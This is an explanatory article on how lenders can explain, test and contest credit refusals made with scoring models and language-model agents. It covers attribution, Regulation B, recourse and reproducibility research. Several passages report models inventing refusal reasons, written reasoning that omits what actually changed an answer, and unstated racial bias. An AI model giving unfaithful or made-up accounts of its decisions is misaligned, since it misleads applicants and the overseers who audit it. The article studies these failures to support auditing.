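
Machine-learning models don't award points, so lenders use attribution methods to explain a decision. The best known, SHAP, takes the difference between an applicant's score and the average score and divides it among the model's inputs. The lender then ranks the inputs by their shares. Attribution is less exact than subtracting points, but it still relies on a fixed list of inputs and a model that the lender can run again.

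### Why an agent's verdict has no such ranking

Suppose the lender drops the 40% rule and asks an agent to read the whole file and decide. The agent's language model receives the application, the bank statements, the bureau report and its instructions as one long text, and generates its answer a few characters at a time. Any part of that text can affect the answer, including details nobody thinks of as factors, such as the order of the documents. The model doesn't assign points for income that the lender could compare with the maximum or with an average applicant's points.

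The agent can still write "refused because of irregular income and high existing debt", but it generates that reason the same way it generates any other text. The lender cannot take the reason directly from the calculation, as it can with the points on a scorecard, so it needs other evidence to know whether the stated reason is true.

Attribution methods, which estimate how much each input contributed to a decision, don't reliably give the decision's true reasons. According to *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026), many of them are designed for tables of clearly defined inputs and are poorly suited to decisions that depend on free text. They can also give different results after small changes to the input.

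Regulation B doesn't settle the matter either. It treats any method that doesn't meet its statistical standards for credit scoring as a "judgmental system", which probably includes an agent's free reading of a file. For these systems, the commentary requires reasons that relate to the factors "actually reviewed by the person making the decision". If the agent decides, there is no such person. If an underwriter signs off after reading only the agent's memo, the notice could comply with the commentary by giving reasons from the memo, even if it leaves out other factors that influenced what the agent wrote.

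A lender can avoid most of this by limiting the agent to extracting values such as monthly income, as in the courier's original case, so that the reasons come from a fixed rule or scorecard. The agent may still get the income wrong, but the error is confined to one number that the applicant can recognise and dispute.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Many lenders want a language model only to turn a scoring model's attributions into readable prose. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), an audit of such explanations for credit risk, describes the usual precautions. Developers give the language model only the few most important factors, tell it not to invent numbers and turn off the randomness in its output. The paper also warns that a fluent but unfounded explanation can persuade people more than the correct one.

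Language models misstate the reasons for a decision fairly often, even when they are given those reasons. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), language models wrote accounts of decisions in four datasets, including German Credit, a standard set of loan applicants. The models received SHAP values, which show the direction and size of each factor's effect on a decision. Every model stated at least 90% of the applicants' details correctly on every dataset, but the models were worse at explaining how those details affected the decision. On German Credit, Mistral Large got the direction of a factor's effect right 81% of the time and its rank right 72% of the time.

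Across all the datasets, 86% of the mistakes about whether a factor helped or hurt the applicant presented a helpful factor as a reason for refusal. On German Credit, many of these mistakes involved details that sound bad but counted in the applicant's favour, such as having no checking account. GPT-4o mini ranked checking-account status first regardless of its actual rank. When nothing in the material seemed to support a refusal, models made up a reason. More expensive models made fewer mistakes, so some of these errors should disappear over time. But an invented reason is the worst error an adverse action notice can contain, because an applicant whose file contains nothing unfavourable may have the best case for reversal.

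Results are poorer still when the language model isn't given the SHAP values. For credit risk models, *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) compares the rankings of factors that language models inferred for themselves with reference rankings from SHAP or logistic regression, a simple statistical model whose weights anyone can inspect. Agreement was generally low, so a lender shouldn't ask a language model to guess why a different model refused someone.

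When the language model makes the decision itself, there is no reference ranking to compare with, so researchers change the input and see how the output changes. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, put hints to the answer into test questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and the experiment used test questions rather than loan files, but it tested faithfulness directly because the researchers knew what had changed each answer.

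*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, reports that reading a model's explanation of its own answer helped to predict how the model would answer related questions. Explanations can therefore be informative on average even when the one given for a particular person is false. That would be good enough for a lender studying its agent's general behavior, but Regulation B applies to each notice separately.

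A lender can run the same kind of test on its own decisions. If the agent gives "high existing debt" as its reason for refusing a loan, the lender can lower the debt in a copy of the file and run the agent again several times. If the agent still refuses, debt was not a principal reason. The lender should also change details that the agent didn't mention, because any detail that reverses the decision probably is a principal reason. This test takes longer than asking the agent for its reasons, but each run takes minutes at most, so lenders could test every refusal they intend to send.

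### Race and other influences that never appear in the reasons

Race is the most serious example of an unstated influence. For *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, Bowen and colleagues (2024) took real mortgage applications and changed only the applicant's stated race and credit score. Models from three leading companies recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants. The gap was widest for people with low credit scores and for riskier loans. Instructing the models to make unbiased decisions removed the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in interest rates.

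The experiment measured recommendations, not explanations, but it shows why a notice can't reveal this kind of influence. Suppose a model refuses a Black applicant with a low score and approves a white applicant with the same file. The notice to the Black applicant would accurately cite the low score, and nobody reading that file alone could tell that race had changed the decision.

In hiring experiments, Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave language models résumés that differed only in signs of race and gender, along with realistic details about the employer. Interview rates differed by up to 12% in favour of Black and female candidates, and the models' written reasoning gave no sign of it. The direction of the bias evidently depends on the model and the task. A lender can't assume it knows which applicants its agent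 disadvantages, or that the agent's reasoning will mention the bias.

Removing race from the file helps only partly, because names, addresses and bank transactions can reveal it. Lenders can check for unequal treatment by running matched pairs of applications through the agent and comparing the decisions, as both teams did. Even after the CFPB's 2026 rule on disparate impact, the current commentary makes it unlawful to treat applicants differently because of race "whether or not it results from a conscious intent to discriminate".

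### Decisions that a lender can no longer reconstruct

All these tests assume that the lender can still run the system that made the decision. Han argues that lenders often can't. He defines a "verifiability gap" as the shortfall between the evidence needed to justify a decision and the evidence the lender has kept:

gap = max(0, verification required − verification available)

The more authority an agent has, the fuller its records need to be, so an agent that refuses loans on its own needs a fuller record than one that summarises files. How well the lender can account for a decision depends on explainability, which is a true account of why the agent acted, and reproducibility, which is the ability to rebuild the process. In Han's model, explainability is the share of important steps the lender recorded multiplied by how faithfully the records reflect the cause of the decision. If the records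 don't reflect the cause at all, keeping more of them doesn't improve explainability.

He also shows mathematically that information lost early in a chain of agents stays lost, so no later agent could recover the courier's missing $800 from a summary. Only a copy of the original statements, or a record of how the first agent sorted the deposits, would reveal the mistake.

In the first of four studies, Han gave 32 invented financial cases, with identical instructions, to four successive releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus over 185 days. The second release reproduced every decision of the first. After that the match fell to about 29 in 32, and every changed decision was more cautious. These decisions would have changed even though the company using the model had changed nothing. The newest release also rejected the setting that turns off randomness, which auditors rely on to repeat a result.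 Across 960 runs at the supplier's default settings, the model departed from its usual verdict only once, when it referred a credit application that was a clear approval and gave a plausible reason based on a single missed payment.

The second study compared different arrangements of agents built on the same small language model. With randomness off, a single agent made the same decisions every time, and so did a chain of ten. But the single agent and the chain agreed on only 16 of the 32 cases, so reorganising the agents had unintentionally changed the lending policy.

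The third study has the result most relevant to credit, though it doesn't involve a language model. Han trained a logistic regression on 5,808 home-equity credit records, then retrained it on 7,745 with the same code and thresholds. The two versions were almost equally accurate overall, but they made different decisions on 23 of 1,937 other applications. The old version estimated one applicant's risk at 0.5580, above the refusal threshold of 0.55. The new version estimated it at 0.5488, so the application went to a person for review instead.

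An auditor with only the new version would find no refusal to explain. With the old version, Han could reproduce the refusal and test its stated reasons by changing one factor at a time. Each of three such changes turned the refusal into a referral, as the stated reasons implied. All 23 applicants whose decisions changed were close to a threshold, where a challenge is also most likely to succeed. The people with the most to gain from an accurate record are therefore the ones whose decisions a retrained model is most likely to change.

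The fourth study used 32 real applications from the same data. With randomness off, a small model gave identical answers and records every time, which would earn full marks in an audit of repeatability. But it approved all 32 applicants, including 12 whom the older regression model had refused, so an agent may be consistent simply because it treats everyone alike. With randomness on, a chain of fifty agents built on the same small model refused 30 of the 32.

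The studies are small, and several used models far weaker than those a bank would choose in 2026. A capable model wouldn't approve everyone, so the fourth study is best read as a warning about what repeatability scores measure. Han didn't measure explainability. The first and third studies matter more in practice, because supplier updates and routine retraining happen at every lender.

For recourse, though, exact reproduction matters less than Han suggests. A reviewer who has the courier's bank statements can recalculate the income without rerunning the agent. Reproduction becomes necessary to find out why the agent decided as it did, for example whether race influenced the decision, or whether the same error affected other applicants.

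### What to save

The record of a decision has to be useful to whoever examines the case months later. It has to exist before anyone complains, because nobody can rebuild it afterwards.

| Save | In the courier's case | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The application, tax return and bank statements as received | Calculating the income again |
| Tool outputs | The bureau report and credit score as returned that day | Ruling out later changes to the credit file |
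| Handoffs | The list of deposits the agent counted or excluded, and the summary it passed on | Finding the step that lost the $800 |
| Policy version | The 40% limit and the definition of income then in force | Separating a wrong figure from an unwelcome rule |
| Model versions and settings | The scoring model itself; for the agent, the exact model release, instructions and randomness settings | Rerunning the decision and testing its reasons |
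| Human actions | What the underwriter opened, changed and approved, and when | Telling a real check from rubber-stamping |
| The notice | The reasons sent, and how the lender chose them | Comparing the stated reasons with the real ones |

Most of these are easy to keep, except the agent's model if a supplier runs it. The lender can store the name of the release, but the supplier can withdraw that release or change the settings it accepts. In that case, Han advises giving the agent less authority or running a model on the lender's own computers.

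The agent's written reasoning belongs in the file and can help a reviewer find the mistake, but the lender should not treat it as proof of the cause. The experiments above show how much it can leave out. The deposit list is better evidence because a reviewer can compare each line with the bank statement.

Regulation B requires creditors to keep applications and the information they used for 25 months after notifying the applicant, or 12 months for most business credit. Lenders can easily overlook the agent's intermediate steps because their older systems never produced any. Those steps contain months of someone's spending, which the lender must protect if it stores them, and keeping old models available takes money and staff time. These are reasons to limit access and set a deletion date, but a lender that keeps only the final decision cannot show a reviewer how the agent reached it.

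### A gap in US bank supervision

US bank regulators have long expected banks to document and test their models, but their latest guidance doesn't cover agents. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced the 2011 version in April. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves each bank to choose suitable controls for them. The guidance also doesn't cover simple arithmetic or fixed rules, is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and doesn't set enforceable standards.

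In the courier's case, the guidance covers the credit score, which was accurate, but not the agent that misread the deposits or the 40% rule that turned the wrong figure into a refusal. Banks can apply the same principles voluntarily, and many probably will, because a regulator can still act on unsafe practices or breaches of the law. In July, the agencies were planning to ask for public comment on generative and agentic AI, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

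### Enforcement so far

The CFPB addressed algorithms directly in two circulars. Circular 2022-03 told creditors that they could not use a complex algorithm if it left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. Circular 2023-03 warned them against picking the closest reason on a sample form, and asked for more detail when the reasons came from unusual data, such as where a person shops. The CFPB withdrew both in May 2025. Regulation B still contains the basic requirements, including the warning about sample forms, so a lender that dropped its controls after the withdrawal would be taking a risk. The withdrawal mainly affects how detailed the reasons must be, since the regulation requires less detail than the circulars did.

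States can also enforce the federal rule through their own law. In July 2025, Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender that used AI models in underwriting. The Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* alleges that staff chose up to three reasons for each refusal notice from a drop-down menu. At various times the menu lacked factors that the models used, such as a measure of loan defaults at the applicant's college, so staff picked another reason. It also alleges that when software that generated reasons automatically failed to produce a specific one, an employee had to work out why the model had refused the applicant without being able to see how the model worked. Earnest denied the allegations.

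An agent could easily repeat that last failure on a larger scale, because it will always produce a fluent reason, even where an employee might have admitted to not knowing. Under the settlement, Earnest must be able to check whether each reason on every notice is accurate. It must also document its underwriting decisions for four years and keep each application's inputs, the model's prediction and how it used that prediction. That is close to the minimum record needed for an agent as well. None of the terms requires Earnest to reconsider the people it refused, so the settlement improves future notices but reverses no past decisions.

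European regulators have fined lenders under data protection law for failing to explain automated refusals. In September 2025 the Hamburg data protection authority (HmbBfDI) announced a €492,000 fine against a financial company that had refused credit card applications automatically. According to the authority's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), several of the applicants had good credit. When applicants asked for an explanation, the company answered with boilerplate, as datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports. Berlin's authority had earlier fined a bank €300,000 over an unexplained card refusal, according to IAPP's *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision-making*. A true explanation would probably have shown the Hamburg applicants with good credit either an error or a rule that had little to do with their ability to pay, which they could then have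 contested.

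## Telling an applicant what to change

A lender can give its true reasons for a refusal without making clear how the applicant could get approved. "Excessive obligations in relation to income" is a lawful reason in the US, but the applicant can't work out from that phrase alone how much debt to pay off, or whether paying it off would be enough. Actionable recourse means telling the applicant what to change.

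*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) points out that advice of this kind assumes the refusal was correct. It is therefore the wrong remedy for the courier, but for an applicant who really did fall short, following it may be the only way to get the loan.

### The cheapest change that works

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, turned the search for advice into an optimization problem. Let x be the applicant's details, f the lender's model and a a change to those details. A(x) is the set of changes this person could actually make. It excludes getting younger, and it lets people gain a degree but not lose one. The problem is then:

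minimize cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = approve and a in A(x)

In words, find the cheapest change the person can make that moves the model's output across the approval threshold.

Suppose a lender scores applicants like this and approves anyone who gets zero or more:

score = 4 + 2 × savings − 3 × card debt − 12 × past default

Savings and card debt are in thousands of dollars, and savings above $3,000 earn no extra points. Past default is 1 for anyone who has ever defaulted on a loan and 0 for everyone else.

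Rosa has $1,000 in savings, $4,000 of card debt and no default. Her score is 4 + 2 − 12 = −6, so the lender refuses her.

| Rosa's options | Money needed | New score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save $2,000 more | $2,000 | −2 | Refused |
| Pay off $2,000 of card debt | $2,000 | 0 | Approved |
| Save $1,500 more and pay off $1,000 | $2,500 | 0 | Approved |

If cost is measured in dollars, the cheapest change is to pay off $2,000 of debt. Saving alone can't get her approved, because savings stop raising her score before it reaches zero.

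Ben's finances are the same as Rosa's, but he defaulted on a loan eight years ago, so his score is −18. If he cleared all his debt and saved $3,000, his score would rise to 4 + 6 − 12 = −2. No change would be enough for Ben, or for anyone else who has ever defaulted.

Ustun and colleagues solve the problem with integer programming, an optimization method that can restrict quantities such as the number of credit cards to whole numbers. For each applicant, the software returns either the easiest change or a proof that none exists. Each search took less than a tenth of a second in their experiments. Repeating the search produces a flipset, their term for a list of alternatives from which the applicant can choose.

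The proof works only for linear models like this one and for fixed rules that a lender can rewrite in the same form. For other models, a linear approximation may find a change that works but can't prove that no change does. If a language model agent reads the whole file and decides, the lender can only edit copies of the file and run the agent again. The lender could find advice for Rosa that way, but could never be sure that no change would work for Ben.

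Dollars are a crude measure of how hard a change is for an applicant. Ustun and colleagues use percentiles instead because they consider moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile of income harder than moving from the 50th to the 55th. But this measure still treats everyone at the same percentile alike, though taking a second job is much harder for a parent of small children than for a single person.

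A lender can run the search on past applicants before it adopts a model. Ustun and colleagues did this with data on 30,000 credit card customers, training a series of models that differed in how strongly training discouraged using many factors. Error rates barely differed between the models, but the one trained with the mildest setting left everyone a route to approval, while those with stricter settings left more and more people without one. The obstacle was a factor recording whether a person had ever defaulted, as in Ben's case. Replacing it with a factor for recent default would let people like Ben eventually qualify.

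In another of their experiments, the training data left out everyone under 35, to mimic how young adults are often missing from credit records. The median young adult then had to move some factor by at least 66 percentile points to get approved, compared with 14 when the training data included young adults.

### Why a true reason can be useless advice

Rosa lost 12 points for her card debt and 4 for her low savings, so a lender could truthfully give both as reasons for refusing her. If she only increases her savings, the lender will refuse her again.

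Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactual explanations, which describe the smallest change that would have produced a different result, for example "If your card debt had been $2,000 lower, we would have approved the loan." They also recommended giving people several of these explanations, because the smallest change isn't always the most useful one.

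In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) contrast counterfactual explanations with the principal reasons that US law requires, which don't show the easiest way to get approved. A lender that sent only counterfactuals could hide that a decision depended largely on something the applicant can't change, such as race. But with only principal reasons, Rosa would have to guess how to get approved. She is better off with both, under separate headings.

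Even an exact counterfactual can mislead, because what an applicant does to change one input can also change another. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a model that uses income and time in the current job. The lender tells an applicant to earn $5,000 more, and the applicant, who may not know that time in the job counts, takes a better-paid job. Time in the job drops to zero and the lender refuses again. If the applicant had waited for a raise instead, both figures would have risen and a smaller raise might have been enough. The lender therefore has to tell applicants what must stay the same as well as what to change.

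The lender also chooses which advice to give. It might tell an applicant how to qualify for a high-interest loan when different changes could have qualified them for a cheap one. Barocas and colleagues suggest making lenders disclose how they generate explanations, and exploring a legal duty to act in the applicant's interest, similar to a lawyer's duty to a client. The disclosure rule would be much easier to introduce. It wouldn't prevent self-serving advice, but it would let a regulator look for it.

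### Measuring which factors can change the result

Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, offer a test that works with any model. A factor's responsiveness score is the share of possible changes to that factor alone that would lead to approval. Suppose Rosa pays off card debt in steps of $1,000. She could end up owing $3,000, $2,000, $1,000 or nothing, and the lender would approve her in the last three cases, so card debt scores 0.75. Her savings score 0 because no change to them alone would lead to approval.

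All of Ben's factors score 0. But an applicant who has to change two things at once can also score 0 on every factor, so a lender needs to search further before it tells anyone that nothing will help.

Cheon and colleagues trained models on three public lending datasets and looked at the people each model refused. Among applicants refused by logistic regression on the home equity loan data, 41% could have got approval by changing one factor, 37% had to change two or more together, and 22% had no route to approval. Across all the datasets and models, the share with no route ranged from 0.2% to 53%. These figures are optimistic, because the researchers ruled out only changes that are impossible for anyone.

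They then listed the four factors that SHAP, the attribution method described earlier, ranked highest for each refused person. On the home equity data, 23% of these lists contained a factor that would work by itself. SHAP therefore missed nearly half of the people who had such a factor. LIME, another common attribution method, found one for only 7%. Removing factors that nobody can change, such as age, raised SHAP's figure to 30%.

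Even when a lender names the right factor, an applicant may also need to know how much to change it and in which direction. One applicant was using 99% of their available credit. The model would approve them if they used less than about 50%, or between about 65% and 68%, but not if they used 55%. Another, with a monthly income of $4,100, could get approved only by earning at least $581 less. Barocas and colleagues thought it unrealistic that a real credit model would be allowed to favor lower income, and a lender can train a model so that extra income never lowers the score. These results come from a model without that constraint, so they are a reason to impose it, but they don't show what lenders' models do now.

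Cheon and colleagues would send these explanations only to people who could change the decision by changing some factor, and would report cases where no factor would work to developers or regulators. A US lender would still have to give its reasons, but it could use responsiveness scores to write the accompanying advice, and it could tell Ben that no change he makes will help under the current policy. That would keep him from paying off debts in a futile attempt to qualify and might send him to another lender sooner.

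### A second refusal after following the letter

Suppose a nurse applies for a personal loan. The lender refuses anyone whose monthly debt payments, including the new loan, would exceed 40% of income, and anyone who has been in their job for less than a year. The nurse started the job seven months ago, earns $4,000 a month, and would have monthly payments of $1,800, or 45% of income.

The lender's agent writes, "We refused your application because your debt payments are too high for your income." This is true. The nurse sells a car to pay off a loan with payments of $200 a month, which brings total debt payments down to $1,600 a month, and applies again two months later. The lender refuses again because the nurse has been in the job for only nine months. If the first letter had given both reasons, the nurse could have kept the car until reaching a year in the job.

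A US lender that relied on both rules should normally disclose both. But software that stops at the first failed rule never checks the second, and an agent that has read all the rules may still mention only one.

In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) measured how often language models make this mistake. In one test case, a family applying for public housing has assets above the $100,000 limit and owns a home it could live in. Either fact excludes the family under federal rules. Google's Gemma-4-12B, a small model that anyone can download, correctly explained that the family's assets were too high and cited the right regulation. But if the family brought its assets under the limit and reapplied, the agency would refuse it again because of the home.

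The study tests for recourse validity, meaning that changing the facts an explanation cites could reverse the decision. A refusal may have several independent reasons, each a set of facts that is enough to cause it, with none that could be left out. To be valid, an explanation must cite at least one changeable fact from every set. The nurse's refusal has two sets, one containing income and debt payments and the other containing time in the job. They have no fact in common, so an explanation that covers only one of them always fails. If the second rule had been a minimum income instead, both sets would have included income, and a large enough raise would have solved both problems.

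The lender can therefore predict the failure from its rules before a model generates any text. The study used seven sets of rules, four for access to computer systems and three for US food assistance, public housing and student aid. In six of them, when a refusal had several independent reasons, citing a single correct reason failed 95% to 100% of the time. The exception was a set of access rules in which the reasons shared a fact, the user's role.

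The study drew 420 refusals from these rules, half with one reason and half with several. Twenty language models wrote 141,750 explanations of them under various instructions, with five attempts at each prompt. When a refusal had several reasons and the models received ordinary instructions to write a short note for the record, the pass rates were:

- 23% to 70% for 11 small open models, which a company can run on its own computers
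- 44% to 97% for four larger open models
- 92% to 99% for five commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did best, at 99%. Letting open models reason at length before answering raised the scores of four of them from 40–77% to 89–99%. Every group did worse as the number of reasons grew.

| Independent reasons | Small open models | Small open models told to name every rule | Open models with extended reasoning | Commercial models |
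|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% |

A lender that uses a leading commercial model would rarely send the nurse the one-reason letter, but the risk is greater for a lender that runs a small model on its own computers to keep its decisions reproducible.

The usual quality checks would not catch the mistake. When a refusal had several reasons, explanations that cited a correct one were no more likely to pass than the others. Arunkumar V also asked three language models to judge the explanations. Asked whether the reasons were correct, the judges rated 84% to 89% of explanations highly, and their ratings were only slightly better than chance at identifying those that passed. Asked whether acting on the explanation would work, the best judge, GPT-6 Luna, almost perfectly separated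 the explanations that passed from those that failed. A lender that already has one model check another's letters can improve the check by asking the second question instead of the first.

### What fixed the explanations, and what didn't

The simplest remedy was to add one sentence telling the model to name every rule that caused the refusal. This raised the pass rate of all 14 open models that had started below 90%, by 14 to 61 percentage points. The commercial models gained at most five points because they had little room to improve. The explanations also got longer, and most of the small models cited more facts unrelated to the refusal. Telling three small models to explain exactly what the person would need to change made almost no difference.

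Those three models did best when they received a full list of reasons computed from the rules, passing 95% of the time on average. The nurse's lender could do the same by having its software check every rule, even after one fails, and give the model the failed rules, the applicant's figures and the limits. The model would then only have to word the letter. This works for fixed rules, but if the agent itself makes the decision, there is nothing to compute the list from.

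If five rules each exclude an applicant, the lender should list all five, even though the Regulation B commentary describes listing more than four reasons as unlikely to help. An applicant who is told about only four and fixes only those will be refused again.

Recourse validity is also a lenient test. An explanation passes if any change to the facts it cites would work, even one it never suggests. Arunkumar V applied a stricter test by extracting the specific changes each explanation proposed and running them through the rules. Thirteen models, including two of the commercial ones, had written directly to the person refused. Their advice worked as written in 8% to 56% of explanations, depending on the model, although 37% to 95% had recourse validity. Every model's advice worked less than four-fifths as often as its explanations had recourse validity. A lender can run the stricter test by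 applying its own advice to a copy of the applicant's file before it sends the letter.

None of the study's rules came from credit. The researcher simplified them into a few categories and counted every combination of facts equally, so the results are not rates for real applicants. Lending policies may also have fewer independent grounds for refusal than benefit rules, which would make the problem rarer. Another language model extracted the cited facts from each explanation. Its output matched one person's judgments on 95% of a sample of 200, but nobody manually checked the extraction of proposed changes. The commercial models ran mostly at low reasoning effort, and three of them did as well or better at high effort.

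The study used language models to simulate readers of the explanations, so it doesn't show what a refused applicant would do with one. Nearly all the models failed to fix every problem when they saw only one reason. In experiments with people, Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, whose work Arunkumar V cites, found that those who faced a single reason for refusal did as well with ordinary reason codes as with counterfactuals. Exact advice may therefore matter most when a refusal has several reasons.

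### Advice that expires

Rosa needs time to pay off $2,000. If the lender raises its pass mark from 0 to 2 in the meantime, she will be refused again with a score of 0, although she did exactly what the lender told her. If the lender had told her to pay off $3,000 instead, she would have a score of 3 and be approved, but she would have to find another $1,000 to protect herself against a change that might never happen.

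*Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (2020) proves a trade-off between the effort needed to follow advice and the chance that a model update will invalidate it. In its experiments, retraining a model on newer data, corrected data or data from another place could invalidate the advice that leading methods gave. *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) presents a method for finding advice that is likely to remain valid after such an update, and tests it on lending and education data.

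Advice to make the smallest change that would reverse a decision is especially fragile because it moves people just past the threshold. In Han's retraining experiment, all the applicants whose decisions changed were close to a threshold, as Rosa would be after paying off exactly $2,000.

Advice can fail even if the lender never changes its model, because the applicant's circumstances can drift, for example through inflation. In *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024) proved that although an extra margin helps for a while, for any fixed margin some trend will eventually defeat it. Recalculating the advice when the person comes back doesn't solve the problem, since the new advice also takes time to follow and may expire too. Their method forecasts the person's situation and aims for the future target. It did better in simulations, but it depends on a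 good forecast, and few lenders could predict an applicant's finances several years ahead. Advice that can be followed in a few months, such as paying off a card, is therefore safer than advice that takes years, such as getting a degree.

According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues argued that the law should treat a counterfactual explanation as a promise, so that an applicant who makes the recommended changes would get the loan even if the model had changed. A lender that tightened its policy because of a recession might reasonably object that it would have to make loans it expects to lose money on. A time limit would deal with most of this objection. The lender could write to Rosa, "If you reduce your card debt to $2,000 by 30 June and nothing else in your application gets worse, we will approve this loan." The lender would carry the risk of a policy change for a few months,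 and it can foresee one better than Rosa can.

### Gaming, and approval without better repayment

Some advice gets a person approved without making them any likelier to repay. Ustun and colleagues built flipsets from the German Credit data, and some of the options included getting a telephone. People in that data who owned a telephone may have repaid more often, but buying one doesn't help anybody repay. If someone approved this way defaults, the lender loses money and the borrower is left with a debt and a damaged credit record.

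Lenders have the same concern about gaming, where applicants change what the model measures without changing what it is meant to predict. If a lender tells applicants to have $3,000 in savings, some will borrow the money from a relative for a week. Lenders may also fear that competitors will collect enough letters to reconstruct their models. Ustun and colleagues mention a crowdsourced attempt in Germany to reverse-engineer the SCHUFA score.

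*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) shows that gaming can also hurt the applicants who follow the advice. Suppose a lender recommends having $3,000 in savings, and thousands of people borrow the money for a week. When the lender retrains its model on their records, savings no longer predict repayment and the model gives them less weight. The next applicant who saves $3,000 on the lender's advice is refused.

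They proved that this can happen when advice acts on, or depends on, factors that are only effects of the outcome the model predicts. In their experiments, standard counterfactual explanations often failed in this way, while a method that recommended changes only to causes of the outcome kept working across a wide range of simulated conditions. Paying off debt lowers Rosa's monthly bills, which plausibly makes her more able to repay. The same would be true of a thousand applicants who paid off debt because the lender told them to.

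The best reply to the worry about gaming is that a lender can check the evidence, for example by asking for six months of statements, and limit its advice to changes that improve repayment. Secrecy instead protects a model that relies on things people can fake. US lenders already have to give reasons, and credit bureaus offer simulators that show people how an action would affect their score. Ustun and colleagues point out that the risk of gaming hasn't stopped either practice. The worry about copying the model is stronger for online tools that let people try hundreds of combinations than for a letter to one applicant, and capping the number of tries would reduce it.

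The difficulty with the reply is that a lender has to know which changes cause better repayment, and its data mostly record which facts are correlated with it. Barocas and colleagues suggest starting with records of people who were once refused and later succeeded. Many lenders hold such records for applicants who came back, including what had changed since the refusal and whether they repaid. These applicants may have been more determined or better off than those who didn't return, so the records will make some advice look more effective than it is. They would still have shown a lender that telling people to get a telephone was a mistake.

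## Showing that a decision was wrong

To get the refusal reversed, the courier has to show that the lender made a mistake, and the proof needed depends on the courier's objection.

| Objection | Example | What would settle it | Who can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data are wrong | The agent counted $3,200 of monthly income instead of $4,000 | Bank statements and the contract with the second firm | Anyone at the lender who can read the records and correct the file |
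| The judgement on correct data is wrong | The income and debts are right, but the lender overestimates the risk that this person will default | Further evidence about the person, or about how reliable the model is in such cases | An underwriter with discretion, helped by the staff who maintain the model |
| The rule is unjustified | The lender treats a contract with a short notice period as no income at all | The reason for the rule, and data on whether it predicts default | Whoever sets credit policy, or a regulator or court if the rule may be unlawful |

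A complaints handler who can correct an income figure may have no power to overrule a credit model or change a policy. The lender therefore has to work out what kind of objection it has received before deciding who should answer.

### One application, refused for two different reasons

Mei Lau, the fictional loan applicant in Thornhill's work on Contestability, receives a net salary of HKD 24,000 a month and a retainer of HKD 6,000 a month for services to a client. The loan requires HKD 30,000 of eligible monthly income, which she meets exactly. The bank's agent classifies her income, applies the rule and refuses the loan without anyone's approval.

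In the version where the agent mistakes the retainer for Mei's own transfers, it counts only HKD 24,000. Unlike the courier's notice, hers names the excluded category, so she can explain what the payments are. The reviewer, Alex Chan, reads the bank statements, the payer's details, the contract, the rule and the saved record of the decision. He corrects the label and withdraws the reason for refusal without needing to know how the model works. The bank records separately that it has resolved her objection, that it has withdrawn the original reason, and that it still has to decide on the loan.

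In the version where the bank's 90-day notice rule excludes the retainer, her eligible income is again HKD 24,000, but this time the figure is correct. She questions the rule and asks how the bank considered the three payments she has already received. Alex has no documented reason for the rule, so he asks the policy's owner for one and does not present a plausible reason as the bank's real one. The refusal stands, and her objection remains open.

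Alex would find it harder to show restraint at a bank where a language model could draft a convincing justification in seconds. Leaving the objection open is honest, but it helps Mei only if the policy's owner must answer by a set date. The bank also has an advantage in any argument about its own terms. *Resolving banking disputes in Hong Kong* notes that banks judge customers' complaints under contracts the banks mostly drafted.

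### Holding a lender to its own standard

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, define a wrong decision by the lender's own aims. Suppose a lender wants to lend to people who will repay, and approves anyone whose chance of repaying is above 90%. Let y be 1 if the person would in fact repay. Let p(x) be the true chance of repayment for people with details x, and let p̂(x̃) be the lender's estimate from the details it holds. There are then three decisions to compare:

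- Right in fact: approve if y = 1
- Right on the evidence: approve if p(x) > 0.9
- What the lender does: approve if p̂(x̃) > 0.9

Comparing them gives four levels of contestability, from the strongest ground for reversal to the weakest.

| Level | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The lender refused someone who would have repaid |
| Epistemic contestability | The lender refused someone whose details justified approval |
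| Somewhere contestability | The model makes a wrong decision about someone with similar details |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for someone with similar details, even if no decision changes |

Common explanation methods reach only the two weakest levels. Freiesleben and colleagues showed this with a model trained on the German Credit data. It refused an applicant a loan of 1,344 but would have approved one of 1,382. This reveals an error, but the error may be in approving the larger loan rather than in the refusal.

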